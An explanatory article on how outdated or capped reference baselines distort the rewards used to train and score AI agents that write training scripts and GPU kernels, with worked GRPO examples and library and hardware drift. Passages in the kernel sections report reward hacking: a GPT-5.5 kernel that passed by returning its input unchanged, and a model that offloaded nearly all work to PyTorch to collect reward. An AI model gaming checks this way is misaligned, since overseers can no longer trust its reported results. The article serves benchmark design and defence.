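# Staleness and ceilings of designer-tuned reference baselines

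## What a reference baseline is and how it becomes a reward

A reference baseline is a solution to a task that the task's designer builds and measures so that later results can be compared with it. In machine-learning research, the task is often to improve existing code, for example by training a model in less time, lowering its error, or running one calculation faster. AI agents (language models that can edit files, run programs and read the output) now do a good deal of this work, and the people who train and test them usually score each attempt by comparing its result with the baseline.

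The baseline, though, is a measurement of code that someone stopped improving, taken on one day and on one machine. Software and hardware keep changing afterward, and agents may do better at the task than the designer had time to. Either can distort the comparison, in ways that depend on how the designer built the task and which formula converts a result into a reward.

### The parts of a scored research task

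Most of these tasks concern either a training script or a GPU kernel. A training script is the program that produces a model. It reads in data and adjusts the model's parameters over thousands of steps to reduce its error, called the loss. A GPU kernel is a much smaller, low-level program that runs a parallel computation, such as multiplying two large matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI models run. Both suit automatic scoring because a program can measure the outcome in steps, seconds or loss.

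*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes a task in which an agent receives a script that trains a small language model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on web text. The agent must reduce the loss on text outside the training data to 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. The original script needs 3,325. The agent may edit only that file and must leave the dataset, batch size and model architecture unchanged. The score is the step count, and a run that never reaches 3.28 gets a penalty score above 7,000.

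The supplied script is the *starting solution*, working code with room for improvement. The program that runs it and counts the steps is the *scorer*. The task also includes everything the agent is not allowed to change, even things the instructions do not mention, such as the installed software and the GPU model.

Most designers also set a budget. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an agent four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to rewrite the training algorithm in a research repository. They then run the submitted code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator hidden from the agent. They put the repository's original code through the same procedure on the same hardware. This makes for a careful baseline, because any win must come from the agent's changes to the code rather than a faster machine or a longer run.

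Many tasks also include a *reference solution*, the designer's own improved version of the starting solution, which shows that improvement is possible and roughly how much. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as the designers to build 210 tasks from published research papers. One agent writes the task, the starting solution and the scorer. A second agent, without access to the first one's implementation, programs the paper's method under the limits that later solvers will face. The measured score of that program becomes the baseline.

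The starting solution can come from someone other than the designer. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* takes its scripts from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, the agent starts from the script that held the previous record.

A scorer for kernels has to check that the code is correct as well as fast, and correctness can be hard to check. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged. Every test input was positive, so it passed, with a measured speedup of 374×.

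### Three ways to turn a result into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted so that behaviour that earned high rewards becomes more likely. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 this way, using a program that computed the reward by compiling, testing and timing each kernel. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write training scripts. In the simpler of their two set-ups for the NanoGPT speedrun, the reward was based on how quickly the script reached a loss of 3.28. Because a reward for finishing quickly could favour scripts that crash immediately, Tian and Yang counted every failed script as having used the full time limit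 and gave it a penalty of −10.

A raw result $v$ may be in minutes, milliseconds or units of loss, so raw results can't be averaged across tasks. Designers convert $v$ in three common ways.

The *normalised score* places the result on a line between two fixed values, known as anchors:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{v - w}{u - w}$$

Here $w$ is the starting solution's result and $u$ is the reference value. The starting solution scores 0 and the reference scores 1. The formula also works when lower results are better, because both differences are then negative and the signs cancel.

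*Speedup* is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's. The designer has to choose either the starting solution or the reference as the baseline, and a reported speedup means little unless the reader knows which.

A *threshold reward* records only whether the result passed a set level. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a threshold in the main metric of *KernelBench*, a set of 250 kernel tasks. For a chosen number *p*, this metric is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the same operation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They started with *p* = 1 and left open the option of raising it as methods improved.

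Suppose a training script takes 100 minutes, the designer's reference solution takes 60, and an agent gets the time down to 50. The normalised score is (50 − 100)/(60 − 100) = 1.25. The speedup is 100/50 = 2.0 over the starting solution and 60/50 = 1.2 over the reference. If the threshold is 60 minutes, the threshold reward is "passed". The table adds the two anchors and a much better result of 25 minutes.

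| Running time | Normalised score | Speedup over start | Speedup over reference | Threshold at 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 min (start) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | not passed |
| 60 min (reference) | 1 | 1.67 | 1.0 | passed |
| 50 min | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.2 | passed |
| 25 min | 1.875 | 4.0 | 2.4 | passed |

Halving the time from 50 minutes to 25 doubles both speedups, raises the normalised score by only 50%, and leaves the threshold reward unchanged. With these anchors, the normalised score could never exceed 2.5, even if the script took no time. These differences matter for training because the model learns from the gaps between rewards. Chi and colleagues write that under pass/fail scoring, whether a submission beat the baseline is "one bit", and most submissions that fail to beat it look alike.

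The table also shows how much the scores depend on the designer's 60. If the designer had worked another week and reached 50, the same agent script would have a normalised score of 1.0 and no speedup over the reference. Only its speedup over the starting solution would stay at 2.0.

The upper anchor $u$ can be a target instead of a reference solution. Wang and colleagues use a target that is either a bound on performance or an idealised solution with information that the agent lacks. In their weather-estimation task, the starting solution has an error of 1.786, the reimplemented paper method has an error of 1.390, and the target is 1.156. The paper method therefore scores (1.390 − 1.786)/(1.156 − 1.786), or about 0.63. If $u$ were set to the paper method's error, that method would score 1 and a solution at the target would score about 1.59. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) assigns 1 to the best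 result known to be attainable, which may be the strongest solution on record, and 0 to the result of a random guess or a default recipe.

The reward also depends on the scale used to measure improvement. One AI4AI-Bench task uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text and is 1 for a perfect model. A submission that lowers perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 closes 71% of the gap to perfect on the raw scale, but 30% on a logarithmic one. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm because it makes perplexity comparable with the measures in their other prediction tasks. Their scale gives the repository's own algorithm 0.1 and the optimum 1, so the submission scores about 0.37.

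### What a baseline number depends on

A baseline usually enters the formula as a bare number, such as 60 minutes or 3,325 steps, but that number is valid only under the conditions in which the designer measured it.

Library versions are the most obvious of these. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's kernels with the ones that companies run, and lists the exact version of every library behind each baseline. The main one for language models is version 0.26.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving them, so a speedup over vLLM in this benchmark is a speedup over that release only.

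Settings within one library can matter as much. In the KernelBench results, kernels written by DeepSeek R1 beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of the single-operation tasks. They beat PyTorch's own compiler on 38%, because the compiler adds overhead that slows small operations considerably. Zhang and colleagues found a more serious case in the same benchmark. Its PyTorch baseline ran without TF32, a mode that runs matrix multiplications on much faster circuits in recent Nvidia GPUs with negligible loss of accuracy. Switching it on takes one line of code. On tasks that chain several operations together, GPT-5.5's kernels had an average speedup of 1.67× over the original baseline. With TF32 on, the average was 0.88×, which means the kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

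Whether a kernel beats the baseline also depends on the hardware. Ouyang and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek R1 kernels for the multi-operation tasks on two Nvidia GPUs, and 36% beat PyTorch on an L40S, compared with 47% on an A10G.

A baseline also reflects the methods its designer knew, and those methods can improve quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants publish their code and build on each other's. The record time fell by 20% in three months, according to *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and many of the techniques responsible had appeared only in the competition's own code. A designer who wrote a reference script just before those months could not have known those techniques.

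The last dependency is the *tuning budget*, meaning the attempts, hours or computing power that went into improving the solution. Designers seldom report it, though RSI-Forge is a partial exception. There, the agent that reimplemented the paper's method used a median of 3% of the model tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) that went into building a task. For the task to go ahead, the agent's solution had to beat the starting solution, but it didn't have to be the best the agent could produce.

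### Staleness and ceilings

*Staleness* is when a baseline loses its meaning because the world has changed since the designer measured it. A *ceiling* is the performance level above which better work no longer earns a better score, and it can be there from the first day.

Staleness and ceilings can occur independently. In the example of the script with the 60-minute reference, the reward could be the plain speedup over the reference, with no upper limit. If a new library version a year later lets the reference code itself finish in 45 minutes on the same machine, an agent that submits exactly that code gets a speedup of 60/45, or 1.33, without improving anything itself. The baseline is then stale, but there is still no ceiling, because a 30-minute script gets 2.0 and a 20-minute script gets 3.0. The threshold reward, by contrast, has a ceiling even on the first day, when the software is exactly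 as the designer left it. An agent that reaches 55 minutes and one that reaches 20 both pass, so the reward cannot separate a modest improvement from a threefold one.

Real benchmarks show the first kind of staleness. FastKernels puts no upper limit on its speedups, but when Oliaro and colleagues compared two vLLM releases 127 days apart, the newer one ran gpt-oss-120b 2.8 times as fast on Nvidia's B200 GPU and 1.04 times as fast on the older H200. If an agent had been tested with the new release against a baseline measured on the old one, most of its B200 speedup would have come from the work of vLLM's programmers.

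Ceilings often sit in the reward formula, in plain view. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) rewards a correct kernel with speedup $s$ by

$$\min\left(0.375 \cdot (\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

which reaches its maximum at a speedup of 4. A kernel that runs ten times as fast as the baseline earns the same as one that runs four times as fast. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) stops counting at 16×, measured against a program on an ordinary processor. The case for such limits is that timings are noisy, and a single freak measurement could otherwise dominate training. *AMDKernelVault* adds that typical speedups during training stay well below the cap, which makes it harmless for as long as that remains true.

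Tehrani and colleagues use a gentler version, a curve that flattens as speedup grows. A correct kernel that only matches the baseline gets a reward of about 0.55, one at 4× gets 0.96, and one at 8× gets 0.999. The reward still rises, but going from 4× to 8× adds less than 0.04.

A weak baseline makes any such limit easier to reach. Suppose the baseline kernel takes 8 milliseconds, so the *AMDKernelVault* reward reaches its maximum at 2 milliseconds. If the designer overlooked a setting that would have cut the baseline to 4 milliseconds, an agent can earn the maximum with a kernel only twice as fast as a fair baseline. A library update that halves the running time a year later has the same effect. The unimproved code then earns 0.375 for its apparent speedup, and doubling its speed once more earns the maximum.

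## When a wrong baseline changes what the agent learns

An error in the baseline does not always affect training. Training updates the model based on how the reward for one attempt compares with the rewards for others, so an error that moves all of those rewards together may have no effect. Depending on the training recipe, a baseline that is wrong by a factor of two can be harmless or can eliminate the learning signal.

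### Errors that cancel

Many recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm converts the reward $r_i$ for each attempt into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

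Suppose a wrong baseline turns every reward $r_i$ into $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\bar{r} + b$, so the distance of each attempt from the mean is $a(r_i - \bar{r})$ and $b$ has dropped out. The standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$. The new advantage is

$$\frac{a(r_i - \bar{r})}{a\sigma} = A_i$$

which is the old one. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is very slightly inexact.)

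If eight attempts at one task finish in 90, 80, 60, 50, 40, 35, 30 and 25 seconds, and the reward is the speedup over a 100-second baseline, the slowest attempt scores 1.11 and the fastest 4.0. If the same baseline code needs only 55 seconds with current software, those scores fall to 0.61 and 2.2. The two attempts' advantages stay at −1.29 and +1.74, because replacing 100 with 55 multiplies all eight rewards by 0.55. The old baseline would therefore overstate the speedups without changing the training.

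The normalised score is just as robust as long as the reference stays better than the starting solution. Moving either anchor changes only the slope and offset of the line, and under that condition both cancel. The script in the earlier example had a starting time of 100 minutes and a reference of 60. If the designer re-measures only the starting solution and it now takes 50 minutes, the score becomes (*v* − 50)/(60 − 50). A 40-minute result then scores −1 and a 55-minute result scores 0.5, so training would favour slower scripts.

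Within a single task, the reward needs no baseline. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes separate GRPO training runs on two research problems. The reward was the raw validation accuracy in one and the reciprocal of the loss in the other. Code that failed to run received a reward of 0. The prompt included the baseline code, but the reward did not depend on the baseline's result.

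### Errors that stay in

Only the division by $\sigma$ removes the factor $a$, and several kernel-training recipes leave it out. *AMDKernelVault* omits it because in many early groups every attempt fails or the rewards are nearly identical, and dividing by a very small $\sigma$ would amplify differences that mean little. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also omits it and only subtracts the average of the other attempts. Without the division, if the reward is a plain speedup, a baseline that is three times too slow triples every advantage on its task. This acts like a larger step size when training on one task, but gives the task three times its proper influence when training on many. A logarithmic reward, which worked best in the tests in *DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026), turns the wrong factor into an added constant, which cancels among correct attempts.

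The cancellation also fails if the algorithm takes the mean over several tasks. Suppose two attempts at one task have speedups of 1.0 and 1.2 over a fair baseline. Two attempts at another task would have the same speedups over a fair baseline, but they score 3.0 and 3.6 because the baseline used there is three times too slow. The pooled mean is 2.2, so both attempts at the second task get a positive advantage and both attempts at the first get a negative one.

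A wrong baseline causes a subtler problem when the reward adds a fixed bonus to the speedup. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave an incorrect kernel a reward of 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. It used GRPO with division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any rescaling of the whole reward. But a wrong baseline rescales only the speedup, so it still shifts the trade-off between correctness and speed.

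Suppose the model can write either a safe kernel that matches a fair baseline or a risky one that is twice as fast when it works. Under this recipe, the risky kernel has the higher expected score if it works more than 57% of the time (1.3/2.3). The break-even point drops to 52% if the baseline is three times too slow, which leads the model to take slightly more risks. It rises to 71% if the baseline is five times too fast, which makes the model noticeably more cautious.

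### Thresholds

A threshold reward discards the size of each result before the algorithm computes advantages, so no later step can correct an error in the baseline. All eight attempts in the example pass the 100-second baseline, so every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even though the fastest attempt took less than a third as long as the slowest.

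Replacing the baseline with a re-measured value of 55 seconds restores the learning signal. Five attempts beat it and get an advantage of +0.77, while the other three get −1.29. The advantage still doesn't reflect how far an attempt is from the baseline. The 50-second attempt gets the same credit as the 25-second one, and the 60-second attempt gets the same penalty as the 90-second one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much such a group can teach. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the update points from the failing attempts towards the passing ones, and its size is proportional to

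$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all of them agree. The table applies this to the eight attempts.

| Baseline | Attempts that beat it | Advantage if passed | Advantage if failed | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 85 s | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 55 s | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 45 s | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
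| 28 s | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 20 s | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

What the model learns also changes before the signal disappears. With a baseline of 85 seconds, the single slow attempt gets a large penalty and the seven others each get a little credit. The model mostly learns to avoid its worst attempts and gets no guidance on improving its best.

A group of $G$ attempts provides no learning signal when they all pass or all fail. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt passes. For a task with a 60% pass rate, under 2% of groups of eight provide no signal. If the baseline goes stale and the pass rate rises to 95%, that share rises to 66%.

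Some groups are silent, meaning they give the model no learning signal, even when nothing is wrong with the scoring. Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, reports 15.75%. Many silent groups therefore don't by themselves show that a baseline has gone stale.

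A common remedy makes this harder to notice. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. In the image-quality work, this eliminated the silent groups and improved accuracy a little, but it required 1.87 times as many attempts and lengthened each pass through the data from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. The project went back to plain GRPO for its final version. On a kernel task with a stale threshold, resampling would drop the task from most batches without raising an error. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes how this filtering biases batches towards the tasks with the fewest silent groups.

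### Tiers relative to PyTorch

The best-documented use of thresholds in kernel training comes from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained a large language model on 6,000 synthetic tasks and gave each finished kernel one of four rewards:

| Reward | Condition |
|---|---|
| −1 | the kernel fails a correctness check |
| 1 | it is correct, but does not cut the running time of ordinary PyTorch by more than 5% |
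| 2 | it cuts the time of ordinary PyTorch by more than 5%, but not that of PyTorch's compiler |
| 3 | it cuts both by more than 5% |

A 5% cut in running time is a speedup of about 1.05×. A kernel that is 1.06× as fast as both baselines earns 3, the same as one that is 10× as fast.

Extra tiers help less than they seem to. Suppose that in the running example ordinary PyTorch takes 100 seconds and the compiler takes 55. The cutoffs are then 95 and 52.25 seconds, so three attempts earn 2 and five earn 3. Under GRPO these rewards give exactly the same advantages as pass or fail at 55 seconds, because only two of the four levels occur and normalisation makes rewards of 2 and 3 equivalent to 0 and 1. If the recorded compiler time is also a stale 100 seconds, all eight attempts earn 3 and every advantage is zero.

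Dai and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than GRPO. In PPO, a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage depends on how far the outcome differs from that prediction. Learning still stalls, as it does with GRPO, once every attempt at a task earns 3, because an accurate critic then predicts 3 and the advantage approaches zero.

Even so, the tiers worked better than using the plain speedup over the compiler as the reward. Dai and colleagues trained a version with each reward. The tiered version beat the compiler on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, compared with 60.4% for the plain-speedup version. Its average speedup over the compiler was also higher, at 2.11× against 1.25× (geometric means over correct kernels), although the tiers gave no extra reward for speedups beyond 5%. This is good evidence that a finer reward is not automatically better.

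This is weaker evidence about later training. The model beat the compiler on only 27.2% of tasks before training, so it could still learn a lot from the top tier. If each attempt has a 96.8% chance of reaching that tier, all eight attempts in a group will reach it about 77% of the time. Further training on tasks of that difficulty would need a faster baseline or a higher tier.

### Caps

Above its cap, a capped reward behaves like a threshold. Liu and colleagues give a correct kernel a reward of 1 plus its speedup over PyTorch, with the speedup capped at 3×. For the eight attempts in the example, the cap has no effect with a baseline of 55 seconds, since even the fastest attempt reaches only 2.2×. With a baseline of 100 seconds, the two fastest attempts tie. With 200 seconds, six tie. With 300 seconds, every attempt is above the cap, so all the advantages are zero.

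Liu and colleagues capped the rewarded speedup at 3× partly because language models rarely exceeded it on such tasks. That reason depends on the models of the time as well as on the baseline. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), an agent system that searches for faster kernels, raised one kernel's speedup over a published baseline from 6.25× to 27.36×. A 3× cap would have given the start and end of that search the same score. The system uses the uncapped speedup as its reward instead of an available score tied to hardware limits, because that score flattens at high speedups.

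In *AMDKernelVault*, where most speedups stayed well below the cap, tests with different caps found that the exact value mattered little.

A limit can do more damage if the scorer also treats very high speedups as a sign of cheating. *MusaCoder* (2026) clips the speedup over PyTorch at a maximum and counts anomalous speedups as failures. This is a sensible defence against kernels that skip the computation. But a weak baseline also inflates the speedups of legitimate kernels, and an excellent kernel that exceeded the anomaly threshold would be counted as a failure.

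### When one task outweighs the rest

Speedups from different tasks are hard to combine even with careful baselines, because tasks differ in how much room for improvement they leave. One bad baseline can also dominate the average. Suppose a model achieves a true speedup of 1.5× on each of four tasks, but the baseline for one of them is twenty times too slow. The measured speedup on that task is 30×, and the average is 8.6×. Improving the inflated task by 10% adds 0.75 to the average, twice the 0.375 gained by doubling the speed on one of the other tasks.

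*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean speedup of 3.12× across the 250 KernelBench tasks, but a median of only 1.42×. The largest speedup was 120×, so a single task contributed about 15% of the sum of all speedups. Another task, which reached 64×, multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference code built the whole diagonal matrix and carried out a full multiplication, mostly by zero, while the model's kernel just scaled each row. The kernel was a real improvement, but the 64× speedup mainly reflects how wasteful the reference was.

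In training, the same imbalance affects how much each task shapes the model. Dai and colleagues abandoned the plain speedup partly because they found it vulnerable to outliers and biased towards kernels that were easy to speed up. Their tiers score every task from −1 to 3, so a baseline error can't make one task worth twenty times another. A wrong baseline can still make a tier too easy or too hard, but the error affects only that task's score.

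Dividing by $\sigma$ is the other way to even out the weights. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine kinds of long-document task, each with its own scoring rule. They computed the average size of the advantages for each kind of task, then measured the variation across the nine as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.54 without dividing by $\sigma$, 0.34 with it, and 0.18 when all questions of one kind shared a divisor. These are text tasks rather than kernels, but a wrong baseline creates the same sort of mismatch in scale. Their complete method, which also adjusts for difficulty, raised the average benchmark score modestly, from 62.2 to 63.0.

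A divisor shared across kernel tasks would not fix a stale baseline on one of them. If a hundred tasks share a divisor and one has speedups inflated twentyfold, that task's advantages remain about twenty times too large relative to the others. Removing the error requires a separate divisor for each task.

The separate divisor has its own drawback because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, where $\sigma$ is small. On the mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that it raised these tasks' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether that is bad depends on which extreme gets the weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that removing the division also reduces the weight of questions with many failures and a few successes, which may be the most useful for learning. With a stale threshold,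 nearly all attempts pass, and the extra weight goes to the occasional attempt that is still too slow.

### When no attempt beats the baseline

A baseline can also be too strong. If the baseline in the example were 20 seconds, all eight attempts would fail, and the advantages would be zero, just as they were at 100 seconds. But the training log would show an average reward of zero, which is more likely to prompt someone to investigate than the perfect score at 100 seconds.

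Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this could easily happen in kernel training. They evaluated finished models on KernelBench tasks that chain several operations, measuring speedups against both ordinary PyTorch and its compiler. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a 1.5× speedup in 7.4% of attempts against ordinary PyTorch and in none against the compiler. The rate fell from 9.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.1% to 1.5% for GPT-5. If training had rewarded only speedups of at least 1.5× over the compiler, the first two models would have had almost nothing to learn from on these tasks.

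But the weaker baseline also had a drawback. In an earlier training run against ordinary PyTorch, the share of kernels that at least matched the baseline kept rising, while the share that reached a 1.2× speedup stalled after about 100 steps. The model had learned to rewrite a trivial part of the computation and leave the rest to PyTorch. In one case its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. Such changes rarely beat the compiler, so the stronger baseline would have exposed them. Liu and colleagues kept the weaker baseline but added a reward for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, and a filter that drops most attempts where this share is small. The share of kernels reaching 1.2× then rose substantially.

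The simplest remedy for an overly strong baseline is to lower the threshold. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that kernels reaching only a fraction of PyTorch's speed could count as successes during training, because PyTorch relies on heavily optimised code and even approaching its speed is useful. With the 20-second baseline, a threshold at half its speed would pass the three of the eight attempts that took less than 40 seconds.

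Another option is to reward intermediate steps toward a fast kernel, but the evidence conflicts. *AMDKernelVault* gives 0.4 for code that compiles, and weakening this staged reward hurt performance in its tests. Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding compilation, and their model began producing kernels that compiled but did not necessarily work. They dropped the idea and let the model revise each kernel over several turns, crediting each turn for the later kernels it led to. The average reward, which had levelled off after 50 steps of single-turn training, then rose steadily.

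Guo and colleagues changed the order of the tasks instead. Their training starts with single-operation programs and moves to longer ones only once the model does well enough on the current length. They warn that if hard tasks come too early, the model may earn only zeros, wasting the computing power used on those attempts.

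## How libraries, hardware and known techniques overtake a fixed baseline

A baseline that was hard to beat on release day becomes easier to beat as libraries, chips and public methods improve. With libraries and chips, simple arithmetic separates the agent's work from the rest. Suppose the designer stored a baseline time $T_{\text{stored}}$, the same code now takes $T_{\text{now}}$ on the system where the agent works, and the agent's version takes $T_{\text{agent}}$ there. The reported speedup is

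$$\frac{T_{\text{stored}}}{T_{\text{agent}}} = \frac{T_{\text{stored}}}{T_{\text{now}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{now}}}{T_{\text{agent}}}$$

The second factor is the agent's own improvement. The first is drift, which an agent collects even by returning the baseline code unchanged.

Once a new training technique is published, an agent can raise the second factor by copying the technique instead of discovering one. This makes the baseline stale even though the drift factor stays at 1, since publication doesn't change the old script's running time.

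### Libraries

PyTorch can run the baseline code of a KernelBench task in two ways. In eager mode, the default, it runs one operation at a time and writes each intermediate result to the GPU's memory. If a programmer wraps the code in the function torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler merges operations where it can, so fewer intermediate results have to be written to memory and read back.

The overhead of PyTorch's compiler makes it easier to beat than eager PyTorch on many single operations, but the compiler can be harder to beat on whole model architectures. On those tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 beat eager PyTorch 12% of the time and the compiler only 4%. They used eager mode as the baseline for the rest of their analysis.

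KernelBench users can take the baseline time from stored timings, which the maintainers provide for several GPUs, or time the PyTorch code live, next to the agent's kernel. Liu and colleagues found kernels that left nearly all the work to PyTorch. These would benefit most from an old stored timing, since each faster PyTorch release speeds them up while the stored time stays the same. Live timing removes this drift because the kernel and the baseline run on the same release. It doesn't make the baseline any stronger, because the kernel is still compared with eager PyTorch.

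METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* gave an early indication of how weak that baseline was. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, re-measured performance on the benchmark in February 2025. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks, including some whose output barely depended on the input, and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. It then gave most models 300 attempts at each task, eight at a time, and based new attempts on earlier ones that ran fast.

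In the original KernelBench results, the best kernel from any model for each task gave an average speedup of 1.05×. METR got 1.81× from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which the original work had also used, and 2.01× after adding the newer o3-mini. (These are geometric means, with a task counted as 1× if every attempt was slower than PyTorch.) METR credits most of the jump to its agent program and prompts, so the jump is little evidence of staleness. But METR also pointed out that torch.compile alone achieved more than the original 1.05×, so a user in early 2025 would have done better to add one line of code than to use the original kernels. METR called the baseline "naive PyTorch, rather than highly optimized CUDA", which made the tasks much easier than kernel work at a large company.

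*Are you using the right baseline for your kernel benchmarks?* (Pramodith B, 2026) compares PyTorch 2.9.1's eager mode with its compiler's four modes on 41 workloads, all run on an H100 GPU. The workloads cover 23 operations common in language models, image models and reinforcement learning, most of them timed at two input sizes.

The two best torch.compile modes averaged nearly twice the speed of eager PyTorch on large inputs, which are typical of training or reading a long prompt. On small inputs, typical of generating text one token at a time, they averaged about 1.7 times its speed. An agent that wraps the supplied code in torch.compile would get those speedups without writing a kernel, unless the scoring rules forbid it.

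When the compiler is the baseline, its mode also matters. A designer who chooses max-autotune to set a harder test for agents could end up with a weaker baseline than the default mode. With small inputs, max-autotune ran slower than eager PyTorch on average. It uses CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay them together. This saves time when a program launches many kernels, but here each test ran a single small operation, and the replay added a fixed overhead of about 0.02 milliseconds.

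The two best modes are close in speed, and neither is fastest on every workload. Max-autotune without CUDA graphs was fastest on 17 of the 23 large workloads, and the default compiler mode was fastest on 10 of the 18 small ones. The faster of the two took between 2.5% and 7.6% less time on average, depending on which mode it was and the input size. These differences are small, but the top tier in Dai and colleagues' reward required a reduction of just over 5%. If a designer times the baseline in the slower mode for a given workload, switching modes could be enough to earn the top reward.

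Library drift is easy to detect. The designer submits the baseline code to the scorer as if it were an agent's work. Its speedup should be 1, within timing noise, and anything higher is drift. The designer can then submit the same code in each compiler mode and with fast settings such as TF32 switched on. An agent could get the same speedups without doing any research. The fastest version is a fairer baseline, but which version is fastest varies, so the designer has to choose it separately for each task. Pramodith B ran every test in a new process so that work cached in one mode could not speed up the next.

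### Hardware

The first entry in the NanoGPT speedrun shows how hardware alone can change a score. The same training run took 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and 45 minutes on eight H100s, the next generation, according to the competition's early record list, which BlinkDL copied into *RWKV-7*, a related project. If a task stores 90 minutes as its baseline and the agent works on H100s, the unmodified script gets a speedup of 2. If the task stores 45 minutes and the agent works on A100s, the agent has to make the script twice as fast to score 1.

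A single conversion factor can't turn A100 baseline times into H100 times, because arithmetic speed and memory speed don't improve equally between chips. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark by its maintainers. Nvidia's specifications for the larger-memory A100 give 312 trillion operations and about 2 terabytes per second. A kernel limited by arithmetic could therefore run up to 3.2 times as fast on the H100, but one limited by memory speed only about 1.6 times as fast. Each task needs its own conversion factor, which can be found reliably only by running the baseline on the new machine.

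Even then, an optimisation can give a larger speedup on one machine than on another. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this on CPUs rather than GPUs. They used three benchmarks (GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency) in which agents speed up real software projects. Each task has a reference solution, usually a change made by the project's developers. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four had the same number of virtual processors and amount of memory.

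They timed the original code and the reference on every machine, so the differences they found remain after live re-measurement. They first checked whether the reference was faster than the original code in all twelve runs. Then they applied the rule each benchmark had used to admit the task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster in every run | Still meets the admission rule in every run | Median change in running time |
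|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

The SWE-Perf result is due to how little its references achieve, not to unusually noisy timing. The median reference changed the running time by 0.03%, while the typical variation between runs was 1.41 percentage points, which was lower than in the other two benchmarks. GSO's references are large improvements, and its low count is probably due in part to a strict rule that requires at least a 1.2× speedup on nearly every selected test. A few tasks failed for other reasons, such as one GSO task that depended on a processor instruction some of the machines lacked.

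Chen and colleagues replayed only the reference solutions across machines, so their study doesn't show whether moving to another machine would change the ranking of agents. They did show that rankings depend on how a benchmark compares an agent with its reference. GSO counts a success only if the agent's code matches or beats the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives the most weight to the lowest ones.

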